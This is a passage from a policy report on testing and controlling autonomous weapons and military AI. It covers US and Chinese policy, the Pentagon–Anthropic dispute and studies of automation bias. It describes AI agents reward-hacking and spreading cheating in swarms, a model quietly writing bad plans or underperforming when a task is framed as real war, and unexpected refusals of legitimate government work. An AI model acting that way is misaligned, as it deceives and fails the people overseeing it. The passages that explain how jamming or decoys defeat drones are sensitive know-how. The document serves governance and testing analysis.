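The 2023 text of Directive 3000.09 covers most of these steps. It requires realistic testing of all autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, regardless of how the Pentagon buys them, to provide confidence that they will work against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Testers must look for unanticipated behavior, test repeatedly against cyberattack, and confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram an AI system on new data. After fielding, the armed service that owns the weapon must monitor it and retest any changes to make sure they haven't weakened critical safety features.

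The directive sets no pass mark. It defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives" and leaves officials to set minimum thresholds. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* says the department lacks standardized, enforceable benchmarks for AI safety. One program might therefore require 299 trials without a failure and another only 29, which would show only 90 percent reliability, and both could claim to comply.

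Two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon at both of the directive's senior reviews. Before development, they check that the testing plans are demanding enough given the possible consequences of an unintended engagement. Before fielding, they check that the weapon was tested under realistic conditions, that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behavior, and that lawyers have completed a legal review.

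Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are certain supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles. The 2023 text added an exemption for weapons that defend unmanned vehicles, as long as they target equipment and not people. Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that much depends on the word "defending". By his reading, the Pentagon could give a robot dog that carries supplies an autonomous cannon for self-defense without asking senior officials.

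The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review "in cases of urgent military need". The waiver clause covers only the review, so the weapon would still have to go through testing. *Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, a section of the U.S. defense act for fiscal 2026, addresses the reporting of such waivers.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much the review matters. A Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through it, and by 2023 officials would no longer comment on specific weapons. The directive also requires AI in weapons to follow the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI, but 29 of that plan's 64 efforts were still incomplete in April 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). The testing rules depend on people to carry them out, and the department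 cut its operational testing office in 2025. Gallego asked Hegseth how the Pentagon would limit the risks if its update to the directive compresses testing further.

### Practices that American and Chinese experts agreed on

Some American and Chinese experts already agree on how to test military AI. In December 2024, after nearly two years of track 2 dialogue (unofficial talks that don't commit any government to anything), they and colleagues from India and Europe completed a white paper with 22 recommended practices. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, summarizes it in *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024). *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV* describes some of the same practices at greater length.

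A careful military would follow most of these practices anyway. Designers should plan for testing from the beginning, and testers should use conditions as close as possible to those of real operations. They should test people and machines together, and the whole system as well as its parts. They should test a system at the limits of what it can handle and check that it can fail safely, especially if it is a lethal autonomous weapon. The experts also want testers to pay special attention to the known limitations of language models, and to identify possible catastrophic errors in advance, above all in strategic command and control. A military should look for hazards again before using a system in a new setting.

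The more demanding practices are for governments to share lessons from developing and using these systems, publish parts of their testing processes, and consider common standards for investigating serious incidents. Governments should also consider which practices could go into a binding agreement. Until states have more experience, the experts want them to follow the precautionary principle, which calls for "caution, pause, and review", though an army that believes its rival is ahead would probably find this the hardest advice to follow.

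Agreement among specialists doesn't show how the PLA tests its weapons. The Central Military Commission's general regulations on testing equipment, in force since February 2022, set out a sequence of performance tests, operational tests and in-service assessment. This looks broadly like the American sequence, but the regulations cover military equipment in general, and China is not known to have published a counterpart to Directive 3000.09. Since 2022, the PLA may have filled some of the gaps in testing standards that Chinese experts complained of in the CSET study.

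### What rivals could show each other

Each side gains if the other tests well, but some information about testing would also help an enemy defeat the weapon.

| Information | Example from the tank-hunting drone | What a rival could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | What counts as a failed trial | Almost nothing |
| Methods | How to calculate the number of trials, or check a simulator against real flights | Almost nothing about this drone |
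| Process standards | Testers repeat the winter trials whenever developers retrain the model | That the army expects to fight in winter |
| Test data | Camera images and flight records | What the drone's sensors can see |
| Failure cases | The images in which it took a snowplow for a tank | How to make decoys that fool it |
| Performance limits | It works 60 percent of the time in snow | When to move tanks |

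Agreeing on vocabulary helps rivals compare test results. If one army counts an attack that its drone broke off as a failure and the other counts it as a success, both could report 99 percent reliability and mean different things. Just Security argues that countries that use the same words differently will struggle to write common rules, or even to agree on what is happening.

Methods and process standards are also fairly safe to share, and the U.S. Department of Defense already publishes some of its own. Its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) is approved for unlimited public release, so Chinese testers can read it without any agreement. Machine-checked proofs of open-source software are also fairly safe to share. Both militaries could use the same proven library without learning anything about each other's weapons, unless someone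 revealed which weapons contained it.

It is harder to decide whether accident reports are safe to share. A report that retraining made a model worse at something it used to do well would be a useful warning to any tester and reveal little. The images that caused the error would also help testers, but they would help an enemy more. A government could share the general lesson and keep the details secret, although its rival might then wonder whether the accident happened as described.

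The safest information to share is also the least reassuring. A published procedure shows that a military knows how to test its weapons, but not whether anyone follows the procedure. Detailed test records would be better evidence, but they would also expose the weaknesses that each side most wants to hide. This tradeoff matters little between states that would test anyway and only want to learn from each other, but it is a serious problem for states that will test only if they can see that their rival does.

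## Predictable behavior, operating limits and the ability to stop a system

Trials show how often a weapon works. A commander also needs to know what it will do on a particular mission and how to stop it if something goes wrong. Armed forces want this knowledge for their own reasons, but some of it would help an enemy, which limits what rivals can tell each other.

### Three meanings of "predictable"

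Suppose a navy flies an armed drone over a busy strait to protect its warships from small attack boats. The drone is repeatable if it does the same thing whenever testers show it the same scene. It is predictable to its operator if she can tell before launch how it will act, even in situations that nobody has tested. It is predictable to the enemy if an attacker can work this out too, by watching the drone or stealing its manual. The navy wants the drone to be repeatable and predictable to its operator, but unpredictable to the enemy.

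A drone can surprise its operator even if its recognition model has no randomness and always gives the same answer to the same image. If the sun is slightly lower, the image changes, and the model might mistake a fishing boat for an attack boat. A drone can also vary its behavior and still be predictable. If it picks random routes within a strait, it rarely flies the same patrol twice, but its operator knows it will stay over the strait.

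Randomness can also make a drone's patrols harder for an enemy to predict. Suppose the strait has four channels and the drone can watch one each night. If it follows a fixed order, an attacker who has watched for a week can always find an empty channel. If it chooses at random, the attacker will run into it one night in four on average, even if the navy publishes its patrol plan.

Decisions to fire are different. Suppose the drone attacks any unidentified boat that comes within 500 meters of a warship at more than 30 knots. An attacker who knows these thresholds will approach at 29 knots. The navy is better off keeping the thresholds fixed and secret than varying them at random, because random thresholds would also prevent the operator from knowing which boats the drone would attack.

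A navy can safely tell a rival how its drones answer radio calls and which way they turn to avoid other aircraft. Rival pilots are then less likely to collide with a drone or mistake a turn for an attack. A pilot who knows the drones always give way could push one off its route, but in peacetime that is mostly a nuisance.

It is harder to decide whether to disclose what the drone does when it loses radio contact. A rival would be relieved to learn that a silent drone is flying home, but an attacker could use the same information to send the drone away by jamming its radio.

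### Limits on area, time and targets

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the latest confirmed version, requires a weapon to complete its attacks within a time and an area that match what its commander and operator intend. If it can't, it must end the attack or get further input from the operator before continuing. The directive gives no figures, so the time limit could be ten minutes or ten hours.

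To enforce an area limit, the drone's software compares its position with a stored boundary and turns back, or locks the warhead, when the drone gets too close. This works only as well as the drone can locate itself. If the enemy jams satellite navigation, the software has to estimate the position from speed and heading, and the error grows. If the error grows by 50 meters a minute, the drone could be a kilometer from its estimated position after 20 minutes, so the software must keep the estimated position at least a kilometer inside the boundary to avoid crossing it. In a square patrol area 10 kilometers on a side, that leaves a square 8 kilometers on a side, or 64 percent of the area.

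Time limits matter because information about targets goes stale. If a scout sees a group of attack boats that can travel at 30 kilometers an hour, after 20 minutes the boats could be anywhere within 10 kilometers, a circle of about 314 square kilometers that may hold many other boats. After 10 minutes the circle is only a quarter of that size. Halving the time limit therefore cuts the number of other boats that a drone sent to attack them might come across by more than half.

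A limit on target type depends on the recognition model, so it fails whenever the model misidentifies a target. The directive also treats type as too loose a limit for a semi-autonomous weapon. An operator can assign such a weapon a particular flotilla of enemy vessels, but not every vessel of a certain class. A drone ordered to attack any boat of one class is therefore an autonomous weapon, however well it recognizes that class.

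Crews can also limit a weapon by the way they launch it. Some homing missiles find their target only after launch. The directive counts them as semi-autonomous if crews use tactics that maximize the chance that only the chosen targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on.

Other limits exist only in orders, so a military can lift them in minutes. Just Security points out that militaries field some weapons capable of full autonomy as semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone." The directive requires American commanders to get senior approval before using or modifying a weapon in certain ways.

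### Stopping a weapon that has lost contact

The directive requires clear procedures for operators to activate and deactivate a weapon's functions, and feedback on its status. The Pentagon's AI principles, which the directive repeats, also require that people be able to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways. An operator-supervised weapon must let its operator end an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", even after a malfunction.

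A stop command usually has to travel by radio, and a jammer drowns out the signal with noise, so the drone never receives it. The directive names jamming as a cause of failure, but its only rule for a weapon that loses contact is the general requirement to stay within its limits.

Designers can instead make the drone depend on a signal every few seconds to continue, and stand down when the signals stop. This works well against accidents. If ordinary faults break the link on one flight in 20, the navy loses 5 percent of its missions. But an enemy who learns of the rule will jam every drone in range, and the navy could then lose nearly all of its missions in the places where it most needs them. An enemy who also learns how the drones stand down may gain even more, since it can capture a drone that lands and follow one that flies straight home. The directive allows for this problem by stating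 that minimizing failures does not mean "achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets."

One compromise is to let the drone finish an attack that a person has already chosen. In Operation Spiderweb, in June 2025, Ukraine used small drones to strike airfields deep inside Russia. According to Just Security, operators selected the final target groups on their screens, and the drones had enough AI on board to correct their course and complete the attack if they lost the signal. Jamming a drone after that selection no longer saves the target, but it does prevent an operator who notices a mistake from calling off the attack.

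This compromise depends on the weapon not searching for new targets once it has no link to an operator. A 2021 United Nations report described the possible use of autonomous weapons in Libya, including the Turkish Kargu-2 drone. Some analysts concluded that the drones had no data link to an operator when they found and attacked convoys and retreating fighters. The manufacturer disputes that the weapon was fully autonomous and says a human operator is meant to carry out its strikes.

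Timers and boundaries keep working under jamming because they are on board, but they can only enforce decisions that people made before launch. If two governments agree on a ceasefire while the drone is in the air, its operators can call off the attack only by sending it a message. If jamming blocks that message, a timer at least limits how long the drone can break the ceasefire, for example by locking the warhead 30 minutes after launch.

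A navy could program its drones to respond differently to lost contact in peace and war. On a peacetime patrol, a drone should stand down, because a stray attack might start a war and a wasted flight matters little by comparison. In wartime, it could finish attacks on targets that an operator had already selected. The navy could tell its rival about the peacetime setting without revealing the wartime one, though the rival couldn't check which setting a particular drone was using.

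A stop command also creates a vulnerability, because an enemy who could forge it might ground a whole fleet with one transmission. The drone therefore has to check that each command is genuine, usually with secret keys that the enemy will try to steal. The directive calls for protection against tampering in proportion to the harm an unauthorized person could do.

### Why general-purpose models are harder to limit

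A drone's recognition model produces a few simple outputs, such as a target's type and position. Separate software can keep the warhead locked unless that position is inside the permitted area, whatever else the model outputs. General-purpose models are harder to check because they produce text, code and plans, and no simple check will reveal that a hospital was left out of a plan. Military staff can restrict which databases the model reads and which programs it operates. They can also have an officer approve each plan, although people tend to trust such systems too readily.

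The model may also do something other than what its users want. In a lawsuit between Anthropic and the Pentagon, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) treats as undisputed that large language models can diverge from their trainers' goals and reflect mistaken judgments in their training data. These risks grow when a model acts with little or no human supervision.

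A military can handle an open refusal more easily than a hidden one. If a model declines to plan an attack, the staff can give the job to someone else, but if it quietly writes a bad plan, they may carry it out.

A model's behavior may also depend on how its users describe the work. A model that does well in an exercise might do worse when the instructions describe an actual war. A drone's recognition model could hardly have this problem, since it receives images but no description of their purpose. Testers can check for the problem in models used by military staff by giving them the same task under different descriptions. Rivals could share this method without revealing what they use their models for.

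Models can also behave differently in groups than they do alone. Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents, which are models that carry out tasks autonomously. Among agents that rarely cheated when they worked alone, 94 percent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheat gave little protection, and the cheating carried over to new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. At that 2 percent rate, about five agents in such a network would cheat without an example to copy, and the others could then copy them.

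Agents that see one another's work might also copy shortcuts from it. Testing each agent alone would miss this, and shutting down the first agent to skip work might be too late if others had already started doing the same. A drone swarm that exchanges only positions and target tracks is less at risk, because its drones don't see one another's work.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Armed forces buy many of their general-purpose models from companies, so companies outside the chain of command may also have a say in what a model does. The Pentagon and Anthropic fought over this in 2026. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that barred its use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those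 two bans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

Anthropic's chief executive explained the refusal on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that leading AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" and would put American troops and civilians at risk. He did not permanently rule out such weapons, and said they might prove critical to national defense. According to Amodei, Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making its models more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted. He also agreed that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions.

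The Pentagon objected to a supplier having any say over its operations. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said the department had other vendors and that they would never hold "any veto power" over it. On 27 February Trump accused Anthropic of trying to dictate how the military fights and ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology.

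Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk on 3 March, relying largely on a memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes Michael's concern that Anthropic could "alter system guardrails and model weights". Weights are the learned numbers that determine what a model does. Michael also wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which raised doubts about whether the company would disable its software. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding.

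Two courts applying different laws reached different results. On 27 August the California court struck down one of the Pentagon's designations and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. It also found that Anthropic had no back door into the deployed models and could not enforce its limits by technical means. A monitoring tool in the government version of Claude records risk scores, but Anthropic can't see them and the tool can't block anything. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

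On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. Anthropic had argued that it had no remote off switch. The majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behavior by training each new version, and that the Pentagon can't keep using old versions forever. The dissenting judge thought the law covered deceptive sabotage, not restrictions a contractor openly enforces. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed it as ongoing in November.

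The Pentagon's worry about training is reasonable, but it applies to every vendor, including those that accept all lawful uses. Models can also refuse requests unexpectedly, even when nobody intends harm. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic had to work with its partners and the government to fix the problem. A similar refusal during a military operation could lead to deaths. The Pentagon can reduce this risk by testing each version before installing it, though tests might miss a model that underperforms only on certain kinds of work.

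A restriction written into a contract is easier to plan around, since the Pentagon knows about it in advance and can buy another model for the job. Dropping the restriction would not have made Claude ready for use in weapons, because Directive 3000.09 would still require realistic tests of any autonomous weapon built on it. The two sides disagreed about whether the vendor could also refuse that use.

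### The rule against vendor control

Trump's June memorandum, NSPM-11, largely adopted the Pentagon's position. Agencies must use contracts "or other means" to ensure that no company or adversary can block, disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on, or make major changes to it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law allows, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, even if those companies are only subcontractors. Agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year, for purposes such as testing, and must report each one to the White House within 30 days.

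The rule concerns what a vendor can do, even if it never does it. This favors models that run on the government's own computers, because a company that hosts a model can usually switch it off. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Nguyen, a former National Security Agency official, says the memorandum gives the government control of deployed systems but doesn't settle who decides the limits on their use, and argues that Congress should decide them. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official writing separately in the same piece, asks how the United States benefits from losing the talent and technology of a leading AI company.

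The memorandum is also unclear about whether a vendor may ever keep the ability to shut a system down. On a strict reading, it allows changes to a system with government approval but never allows a vendor to keep the power to disable it. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes a looser rule, under which nobody can disable, degrade or modify a system "without prior approval."

The difference would matter in an emergency, because the vendor may be the first to discover that hackers have tampered with a model or that it fails silently on some tasks. The government could approve a shutdown procedure in advance under the looser rule, but under the strict one the vendor could only warn the military and wait for an official to act.

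## Human control in US and Chinese official policy

The Pentagon and Anthropic fought over whether a company may restrict military AI. Governments must also settle which decisions their own officers must make and which they may leave to a weapon. American and Chinese officials both say people must remain responsible for the use of force, but neither government's main published policies clearly require a person to approve each attack.

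### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Under the 2023 text of Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense must design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The Congressional Research Service explains that this requires human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but not manual control of the weapon.

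Suppose a navy commander is about to launch an armed drone over a busy strait. She judges that attack boats are probably nearby and that few fishing boats are out at this hour, and she limits the drone to searching a small area for 30 minutes. If the drone then finds and attacks a boat without her further approval, the Pentagon can still count her decisions as human judgment. The same decisions might not be enough over a crowded harbor, where much more would depend on how well the drone tells boats apart.

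Requiring a person to approve each attack would be a military disadvantage in some situations. The crew of a ship under fire from dozens of missiles has only seconds to respond, too little time to approve each interception. A drone that needs approval cannot attack once the enemy jams its radio. The Pentagon therefore wrote its policy directive to permit autonomous weapons under certain conditions. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the directive is meant to ensure that the department can field such weapons safely and lawfully if it needs them. People often describe American policy as requiring a "human in the loop", but CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published before the 2023 rewrite, noted that the phrase did not appear in the directive.

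The word "appropriate" is deliberately vague. In 2016 American diplomats said that the right level of judgment depends on a weapon's operating environment, according to Just Security. A US government paper from 2018 added that it can differ between functions of the same weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized the Pentagon for keeping the ambiguity when it rewrote the directive. The criticism is fair, since the Pentagon decides what is appropriate and outsiders have no fixed standard to hold it to. But a single level would probably be too strict for missile defense or too loose for a drone that hunts people.

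The directive is more specific about what operators need to exercise judgment. The weapon's controls must clearly show which actions the operator has to perform and which the weapon will perform. The armed services must certify that operators are trained to exercise judgment, and the training must cover how the weapon may behave when an enemy interferes with it. Before the weapon is fielded, senior officials must verify that tests or exercises have shown the controls, doctrine and training to be good enough.

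### Which weapons need senior approval

The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review. Its other exemptions cover only weapons that attack equipment, so an autonomous weapon that targets people needs approval unless there is an urgent waiver.

For example, a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles under an operator's supervision is exempt from review, but the navy needs approval if it wants the gun to fire on swimmers by itself. An autonomous drone that only jams enemy radios is exempt because it uses no physical force and attacks only equipment. A drone that can attack only the tanks an operator has selected is also exempt, but if the army adds a mode in which the drone selects tanks itself, the army has to submit the drone for review.

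An approved weapon needs a new review if the army changes its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets so much that it falls outside what officials approved. It also needs one if the army expects substantially different countermeasures from the enemy. The directive gives no numerical test, so officials have to decide case by case whether, for example, retraining a drone to recognize tanks in snow requires a new review.

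### What changed in 2026

The update that Trump ordered in June is still unconfirmed, but the order suggests what the White House wants. It calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities" and doesn't mention human judgment. It defines the chain of command as the succession of properly designated people who exercise authority "to accomplish a lawful objective."

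The Pentagon could follow this order and keep its current human-judgment standard, but following the chain of command is different from exercising judgment. A drone that attacks only on an officer's valid order stays within the chain of command, even if the officer thought about it for only two seconds. The human-judgment standard is meant to ensure that the officer also understands the weapon and has a chance to think.

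The Senate Armed Services Committee went further in its draft of the defense bill for fiscal 2027, which it finished in June. Arms Control Today reports that the draft would write a more detailed version of the human-judgment standard into law. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene, and end an attack. The weapon would need a fail-safe that lets people take manual control, and would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The draft would also bar the use of AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed in 2024 to keep that decision under human control. But the committee also largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI and autonomy.

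A law would make the American standard harder to abandon. The Pentagon can rewrite its own directive as long as it notifies the congressional defense committees within 30 days, but only Congress can change a law. A rival would therefore have some reason to rely more on the standard if it were law.

### China's definition of an unacceptable weapon

In an April 2018 paper for United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, China listed five features that define a lethal autonomous weapon system. In a second paper in 2022, it used much the same list to define "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), by a group convened by Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), reproduces the 2022 list.

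A weapon must have all five features to count. Applying the list to the Harpy, an Israeli drone that seeks out enemy radars, shows how much this requirement excludes.

| Feature | Meaning | Does the Harpy have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | The weapon can kill | Yes |
| Full autonomy | No human intervenes or has control at any point in the mission | Arguably, if the mission starts at launch |
| Irreversibility | Nobody can stop the weapon once it is activated | Only if its crew can't call it back |
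| Indiscriminate killing | The weapon kills regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets | No, it looks for radar emitters |
| Evolution | The weapon learns from its surroundings and gains functions that people did not expect | No |

The Harpy arguably meets the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, but it isn't an unacceptable weapon under China's definition because it lacks at least two of the required features. China had already bought Harpys from Israel in the 1990s.

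A weapon could be much more dangerous than the Harpy and still be outside the definition. A drone that learns in the field and attacks everyone it sees would not count as unacceptable if it had a working off switch, because it would not be irreversible. China says that the features of an unacceptable weapon are "not limited to" these five, but if a weapon must have every feature on the list, adding more would make the definition even narrower.

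Hardly any army would want a weapon with all five features, because it couldn't stop the weapon from killing its own soldiers. China would therefore lose almost nothing by giving up such weapons. A ban would be easy to agree to but would have almost no depth, by the measure Downs and colleagues apply to treaties. China's offer in 2018 was even narrower, because its diplomats supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons but not on developing them (Kania, 2018, *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*).

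### Chinese policy since 2018

In December 2021 China submitted a position paper on military AI in general. According to *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025), by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, it covered eight subjects, from strategic security and military policy to research and international cooperation. In the 2021 paper, China called for weapons to stay under human control and for people to be able to suspend them at any time, which is a much broader demand than a ban on weapons with all five features.

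The 2022 paper combined the two approaches by proposing that countries prohibit unacceptable autonomous weapons and regulate "acceptable" ones. Acceptable weapons could be highly autonomous but would always have to remain under human control and allow people to intervene at any time. China also opposed general bans, arguing that a weapon with autonomy at some steps of an attack isn't necessarily indiscriminate and that a broad ban could weaken countries' legitimate defenses.

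Many weapons fit neither category. If a Harpy's crew can't call it back after launch, it isn't "acceptable", because nobody can intervene, but it isn't "unacceptable" either, because it looks for a particular kind of target and doesn't learn. The same is true of many ordinary fire-and-forget missiles. Taken literally, the demand for intervention "at any time" is stricter than American policy, and no drone could meet it while the enemy is jamming its radio. China has not publicly explained which rule would apply to these weapons.

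In an April 2025 submission to the UN, China repeated that weapons must be under human control and that people must bear final responsibility. It also proposed a system for testing and assessing AI according to risk, and asked major powers not to seek "absolute military advantage" through AI. China restated its general approach to military AI in an arms control white paper that November, and its Defense Ministry issued a statement on human-led military AI in March 2026.

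In these documents, China tells other governments what it thinks all countries should do. The documents don't include instructions for Chinese drone operators, and the PLA is not known to have published any.

### The two policies compared

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| What people must control | The use of force by autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | "Relevant weapon systems", without a definition |
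| When they control it | Mainly when designing, planning and launching; also during the attack if the weapon is operator-supervised | At any time |
| Who controls it | Commanders and operators, with senior officials approving some weapons | "Humans", with no rank or office named |
| Exceptions | The directive excludes cyber capabilities and mines, among others; some weapons are exempt from senior review, and officials can waive it | None stated |
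| Legal force | Binding within the Defense Department, which can rewrite it | Statements of policy to other governments |
| Public evidence of practice | A detailed directive, but little about how officials apply it to particular weapons | Statements and military articles, but no known public rules for PLA units |

China's public standard is stricter as written but much less specific. An American officer who ignores the directive violates department policy, but it would be hard to say which rule a Chinese officer had broken by launching a weapon that nobody could stop.

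The American rules don't guarantee good practice either. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) covers an October report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Officials said that the Pentagon's AI weapons and other projects don't always closely follow its own guidelines. The auditors surveyed projects including systems for recognizing targets and seeing through camouflage. Their findings concern the Pentagon's AI guidelines in general, not whether any weapon has violated the human-judgment standard. Still, the report shows that auditors can check the Pentagon and publish what they find. China has no comparable public reports on the PLA.

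### Approval or supervision

Chinese military writers have debated how much people should do once combat speeds up. A person might approve each attack before it happens, often called being "in the loop", or watch a machine that attacks by itself and be able to stop it, called being "on the loop". *Battlefield Singularity* (Kania, 2017) describes PLA writers who expect even supervision to become difficult because combat will eventually move too fast for human minds to keep up. *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (Allen, 2019) reports that Zeng Yi, an executive at the state-owned arms maker Norinco, predicted battlefields with no people fighting on them.

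By contrast, the many *PLA Daily* articles that Lim counted give commanders final authority over AI. But commanders could have that authority whether they approve every attack or approve a plan and let the drones choose targets within it.

The CISS experts interpreted "meaningful human control" to mean that people confirm a target and confirm again before the strike. They also defined "operation authorization" as giving an AI system authority to decide and act by itself within set limits, under human supervision. Two of the group's 14 members work at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, and two others are retired senior colonels. The group's definitions don't commit the PLA to either kind of control, but they suggest that Chinese specialists with military ties accept both.

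The two arrangements differ most when the operator does nothing. Suppose one operator is responsible for 40 drones, and each finds a possible target every minute. She has an average of 1.5 seconds per target, too little to check anything, whether her job is to approve attacks or to veto them. If she runs out of time, drones that need her approval hold their fire, while drones she only supervises attack. If jamming cuts her off, drones that need approval also stop attacking, but supervised ones may carry on.

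### The Party's reasons for central command

The Chinese Communist Party's wish to control the army also affects how the PLA can use AI. Party committees make major decisions in PLA units, where political commissars share leadership with commanders. A committee can't easily keep up with software that proposes a new plan every few seconds. The Party also wouldn't want a local commander to be able to start a war by launching a drone swarm that headquarters can't call back.

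But central command is different from human control over each attack. If headquarters locked the targets into the drones' software and a column of refugees then moved into the target area, nobody nearby could stop the attack. The Party's interest in central command is therefore a good reason to expect the PLA to control who can give orders to a weapon, but a weaker reason to expect it to keep a person involved in each strike.

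The American memorandum similarly emphasizes the chain of command. Both governments want to be sure that a weapon accepts orders only from people authorized to give them. They could probably discuss how to authenticate orders and record who gave them, although neither would reveal the codes it uses.

### Work on a shared glossary

American and Chinese experts have also worked on a shared glossary of military AI terms. In its 2024 findings, the CISS group gave its understanding of 26 terms or groups of terms. Several differ from official American definitions, so negotiators could agree on a word but mean different things by it.

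**Meaningful human control.** The Chinese experts note that scholars developed this term and that it is not an official military one. They understand it as human confirmation at key points, including just before a strike, which would require more than the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment". If the two governments promised meaningful human control without defining it, Chinese officials might later accuse the United States of breaking the promise with a weapon that follows Directive 3000.09.

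The White House memorandum treats reliability and robustness as separate properties. The Chinese experts' definition of reliability includes robustness, some resistance to attack, and a fallback for severe problems. A tank-hunting drone that works 99 times in 100 on dry ground but fails in snow could therefore be reliable by the American definition but not by the Chinese one.

The Chinese definition of controllability is broader than the White House's. The Chinese experts also call it "human control", and they want human judgment involved from research through use. They want people to be able to direct, supervise, suspend or terminate a system, and they require that people bear final responsibility. Both definitions include being able to see what a system is doing and stop it.

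In American doctrine, a **decision point** is a time and place where a commander expects to make a key decision. The Chinese experts found no exact equivalent. The nearest concept they offer is the decision itself, which a commander makes after receiving a superior's order and working out what the superior intends. An agreement that a person must be present "at each decision point" could therefore confuse both sides.

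The Chinese glossary defines "target confirmation" as the AI system itself confirming that a target is what it seems to be and that attacking it is lawful. An American reader might assume the term means that a person has checked. In the Chinese experts' account of meaningful human control, people also verify targets, so the glossary leaves it somewhat unclear which checks the system does and which a person does.

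**Transparency.** The Chinese experts want people to be able to understand how an AI system works, but not in ways that harm national interests. The Pentagon also keeps details of its weapons secret, so the two sides don't disagree much here, but both will limit what they share.

Most of these differences are fairly easy to fix. Negotiators could avoid "reliable" and write that a drone must recognize tanks in both dry weather and snow. "Human control" is harder, because the vague wording lets each government keep its options open. Negotiators would probably make more progress by specifying what should happen in particular situations, such as when a drone loses contact on a peacetime patrol. In Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, published after the glossary, an American and a Chinese author each discuss steps the two countries could take on acceptable uses of AI in national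 security.

### Whether a person in the process provides real control

Keeping a person involved helps only if that person notices when the machine is wrong. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) studied this in a preregistered experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some then received advice from either a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answers.

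How much people relied on the AI depended on their knowledge of the technology, the difficulty of the task and their confidence in themselves. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly more likely to distrust it. People who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and this bias leveled off among those who knew the most.

If soldiers behave the same way, a short introductory course might make them trust AI too much. The experiment doesn't prove this, since it compared people with different backgrounds and did not train anyone. The participants were also members of the public, and nobody would die if they made a mistake.

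*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024) describes two experiments that simulated decisions about drone strikes. Participants saw ambiguous images and judged whether each showed an enemy or civilians. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their decision in most cases, and their accuracy fell substantially.

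A calculation with invented numbers shows how bad advice can make a person worse than no advice at all. Suppose an operator is right 70 percent of the time by herself, and software disagrees with her at random half the time. Whenever it disagrees, there is a two-thirds chance that she changes her answer. On the half of the images where the software agrees, she is still right 70 percent of the time. On the other half, she is right if she keeps a correct answer or abandons a wrong one:

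(1/3 × 0.7) + (2/3 × 0.3) = 0.43

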